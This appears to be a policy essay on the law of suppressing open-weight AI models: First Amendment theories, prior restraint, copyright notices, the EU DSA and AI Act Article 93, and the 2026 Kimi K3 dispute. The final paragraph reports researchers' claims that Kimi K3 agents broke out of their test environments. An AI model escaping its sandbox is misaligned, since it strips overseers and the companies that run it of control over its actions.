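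Rozenshtein allows two exceptions. If somebody published weights as a protest against regulation, a court would apply intermediate scrutiny. A ban on distributing weights might also violate the rights of people who want to use the model, just as the government could not ban a video game by calling its program machine code. Rozenshtein considers the second exception minor because most people use models in the cloud and don't need the weights. But if the government banned an open model everywhere, its users would have no cloud version to turn to, so this exception could matter a good deal in attempts to shut a model down.

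*Regulations Targeting Large Language Models Warrant Strict Scrutiny Under the First Amendment* (Paradis, 2024) makes the opposing case. It separates an AI system's algorithms, which are instructions that governments have some freedom to restrict, from its weights, which are data. A language model's weights encode a huge collection of human speech that its developers selected and arranged. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court treated curating other people's speech as expressive, even when an algorithm does it. A model trained only on Fox News transcripts would answer differently from one trained only on MSNBC transcripts, and Paradis sees that difference as the developers' point of view.

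Paradis also argues that speech doesn't have to be readable in its raw form. Nobody can read the pits on a compact disc, yet the government can't ban the music on it. This is a good answer to Rozenshtein's point about unreadable numbers. But a disc plays the recording its maker chose, while a model produces answers its developer has never seen, to questions the developer did not expect. *AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment Problem*, which Rozenshtein wrote with Peter Salib and Doni Bloomfield for Lawfare, argues that such answers are not really communication between humans.

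A court might well take a position between these two. In 2001, a federal appeals court accepted that a program for unlocking DVDs was speech, but upheld an order against distributing it because the order targeted what the program did. A law against publishing models that can help design a virus also targets what the models do. That reasoning would not cover a ban on models that criticise the government, and it might not cover a ban on all weights from China, since most of them are harmless.

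Mark and Scher (2025), who want strict limits on AI, conclude in *Governing AI R&D* that the First Amendment probably doesn't protect weights. They still expect legal trouble for restrictions on open release, which they classify as an administrative prior restraint, a requirement to get official permission before publishing. Courts are more suspicious of prior restraints than of punishment after publication, but punishing someone for publishing weights does not get the file back.

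Prior restraints are also hard to maintain when the same information appears elsewhere. In 1979 a federal judge stopped *The Progressive*, a magazine, from printing an article about how hydrogen bombs work. The government dropped the case after a newspaper published similar material. If a model's weights had leaked onto BitTorrent, a company ordered not to publish them could similarly argue that the order no longer kept them secret.

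It is unclear whether model weights are speech, but Vagle (2026) argues in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* that any licensing system should include First Amendment protections without waiting for the courts to decide. There is a precedent for such protections in *Freedman v. Maryland*, a 1965 case about film censorship. The Supreme Court ruled that a censor who wants to ban a film must go to court and prove that the law does not protect it. Any restraint before the court's decision must be brief, and the court must decide quickly.

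Under these protections, an agency could delay the release of weights for a short, fixed period while it tested the model, and would then have to approve the release or persuade a judge to block it. This process would be slower, but the delay matters little if the weights stay private in the meantime. It would also avoid the worse outcome in which a court strikes down the whole licensing system after several years and every blocked model becomes publishable on the same day.

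### Copyright notices

A company that wants weights taken offline will usually start with a copyright notice. Under American law, a website is not liable for files its users post if it removes them promptly after a valid notice. The user can object, and the site must then restore the file within 10 to 14 business days unless the sender goes to court. In 2023, GitHub removed 403 repositories in response to a notice from Meta, without a judge reviewing the claim.

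Meta may not have owned a copyright in the weights. American copyright requires a human author and some creativity, and effort alone is not enough. Software rather than a person sets the value of every weight. A developer could answer that people chose the training data and designed the process, but those choices may be too remote from the final numbers. If a user challenged the copyright at trial, the developer might lose.

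Copyright is even less useful against a model that its developer deliberately published. OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b under the Apache 2.0 licence, which irrevocably permits users to copy it, so OpenAI could not later send valid takedown notices against people who had kept to the terms.

Other people's copyrights may be a bigger threat to open models. In November 2025 a Munich court ruled that OpenAI's models contained memorised copies of song lyrics. The same month, the High Court in London ruled that the image generator Stable Diffusion was not an infringing copy of the photographs used to train it, because the model did not store them. If courts follow the Munich decision, a songwriter could demand that a European host remove a model even if its developer wanted it to stay online.

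A notice also needs a recipient, which on IPFS can be a pinning company or a gateway operator. It could go to a volunteer's internet provider too, but the provider doesn't store the file and can't delete it.

### What the European Union can order

The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) has a similar rule for hosts but covers all illegal content, not just copyright infringement. A host is not liable for a file until it knows the file is illegal, and must then quickly remove it or block access. Anyone can notify a host of illegal content, and national authorities can order the host to act against it. The DSA also bars governments from requiring hosts to monitor everything they store, so someone can upload a removed model again under another name, and it can stay up until somebody notices.

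The DSA applies to services normally provided for payment, so a pinning company clearly qualifies as a host, while someone who keeps a model on a home computer for free probably doesn't. Arweave miners are harder to classify because the protocol pays them, but they have no customers and may not know what is in the encrypted chunks.

Under Article 93 of the AI Act, the European Commission can request that the provider (developer) of a general-purpose model restrict the model's availability, withdraw it or recall it. This power has applied since 2 August 2026. A provider that refuses can face a fine of up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Act exempts providers of open models from some of its paperwork, but not from this power.

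The Act defines "withdrawal" and "recall" only for AI systems, the products companies build with models. Withdrawal means keeping a system from reaching new customers, while recall means getting it back from existing customers, taking it out of service or disabling it. Anthropic did something close to a recall in June 2026 by closing access on its own servers. It is much less clear what a developer would have to do to withdraw or recall published weights.

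A developer who put a model on IPFS could stop pinning it, cancel any contracts with pinning companies and ask gateways to add the CID to their denylists. That would take the model offline if nobody else had a copy. On Arweave, the developer couldn't delete the file or get back the money that pays for its storage, and could only ask miners and gateways to block it. A developer who controlled a payment contract could also remove the model from that contract if the code allowed it.

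*Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) is right that released weights "cannot be recalled" if recall means getting every copy back. Carmakers and toymakers never get every item back either, but regulators still order recalls because most customers prefer to return a dangerous product. Most businesses would presumably stop using a model that the Commission had recalled. Unreturned weights are a bigger problem than unreturned toys, though, because one person with a copy can supply thousands of others.

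Article 93 also leaves a gap when someone other than the developer republishes a model. A person who uploads an unchanged copy has not developed the model and is probably not its provider, so the Commission would have to rely on hosts to remove the copy. If the developer has gone bankrupt, or was a group known only by pseudonyms, the Commission would have nobody to fine.

### The dispute over Kimi K3

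On 16 July 2026, the Beijing company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, an open-weight model close to the best American ones. Within days, US officials were discussing restrictions on Chinese open-weight models.

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the White House could sanction Chinese laboratories that release such models. Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, accused Moonshot of distillation, or training a model on the answers of a stronger one, in this case Anthropic's. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic and Nvidia come out against blanket bans on open-weight AI models* (2026) says the Commerce Department had considered putting several Chinese AI companies on its Entity List the year before, and describes listing as an effective ban on using their models without a licence. That description is questionable, because the Entity List mainly restricts what people may send to a listed company,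 and someone who downloads a published file sends the company nothing.

Sanctions would have faced a separate legal problem, because the main sanctions statute does not let the president restrict the import of information or informational materials. In 2020 a federal judge relied partly on that exception to stop the government from banning new downloads of TikTok. Moonshot's users could argue that weights are informational material, and the courts would again face the question of whether weights convey information to people or only give instructions to machines.

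American companies were divided at first. On 22 July, Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) reported that the two leading laboratories wanted more scrutiny of open weights. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, warned that this could protect the largest companies from competition. Two days later, Nvidia and others published *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), an open letter that compares open weights to the open-source software behind most of the internet. PPC Land's *Anthropic faces open weights ban accusations as 77 firms sign letter* counted 77 organisations among its signatories. Google and OpenAI signed over the weekend, leaving Anthropic as the only leading American laboratory that had declined to sign, according to Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026).

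In a statement published by Anthropic on 27 July, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied that the company had "never advocated for a ban on open-weights models". He wrote that the greater danger is an authoritarian government building the most powerful AI and using it for military superiority or repression, which it could do without publishing any weights. He is also concerned that people will use models for cyberattacks or biological weapons, and says open weights increase this risk because developers can't monitor their use or withdraw them. He recommends stopping the sale of advanced chips to China, acting against large-scale distillation and testing all sufficiently capable models before release, whether open or closed.

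Amodei also rejects the letter's claim that broad access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. A capable model might help someone make a dangerous virus quickly, while developing and distributing a vaccine takes years. Anthropic sells access to closed models and would benefit from restrictions on its free competitors, which is a reason to be wary of its advice. But testing would apply to its own models too, and its commercial interest does not make the argument about viruses wrong.

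The proposed restrictions seem to have stalled. According to MacCarthy, by mid-August the industry's campaign had helped keep open models out of the government's safety review. In November, Tridgell, Sharma and Meyers were still asking in *Where the Weight Lies* (2026) what a ban on open-weight models would look like and whether anyone could implement it.

### Banning companies from using a model

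A government that can't delete a model can still forbid companies to host or use it. The United States took a similar step in 2024, when the Commerce Department banned the Russian antivirus company Kaspersky from selling its software to Americans and, from 29 September, from updating copies they already had. Customers could keep using those copies without penalty, but antivirus software soon becomes useless without updates. An AI model does not need updates to keep working, so a ban of this kind would have to cover use as well as sales.

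MacCarthy argues that such a ban would work well enough. American law can reach Hugging Face and the large cloud companies, and a dangerous model that survived only in the darker parts of the internet wouldn't appeal to ordinary businesses. MacCarthy compares the ban to laws against guns and pirated films, which governments find worthwhile even though they don't stop every offender. The main limit MacCarthy sees is that American law may not reach hosts and users abroad, so the paper calls for cooperation with China.

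Sanctions sharply reduced the use of Tornado Cash, a cryptocurrency mixer, even though its users valued secrecy. A ban on an AI model would probably deter banks and hospitals more, because they have far more to lose from breaking the law and can switch to a legal model.

However, MacCarthy overstates the case in writing that bad actors would have to get the weights from a platform like Hugging Face or run them on a large company's servers. They could get the weights through BitTorrent or on a disk from a friend. Running the model would be harder, because Kimi K3 is even larger than Kimi-K2.5. Its size would be a serious obstacle for a teenager with a gaming PC but only a minor one for a criminal group.

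Amodei opposes a ban on business use because people planning a biological attack are unlikely to be legitimate American companies. His objection holds if the ban is meant to stop a small group from making a virus, since the ban would take the model away from nearly everyone except that group. But if the worry is that thousands of companies will run agents that break out of their test environments, as cybersecurity researchers say Kimi K3 did, removing the model from those companies would prevent a large share of the accidents.
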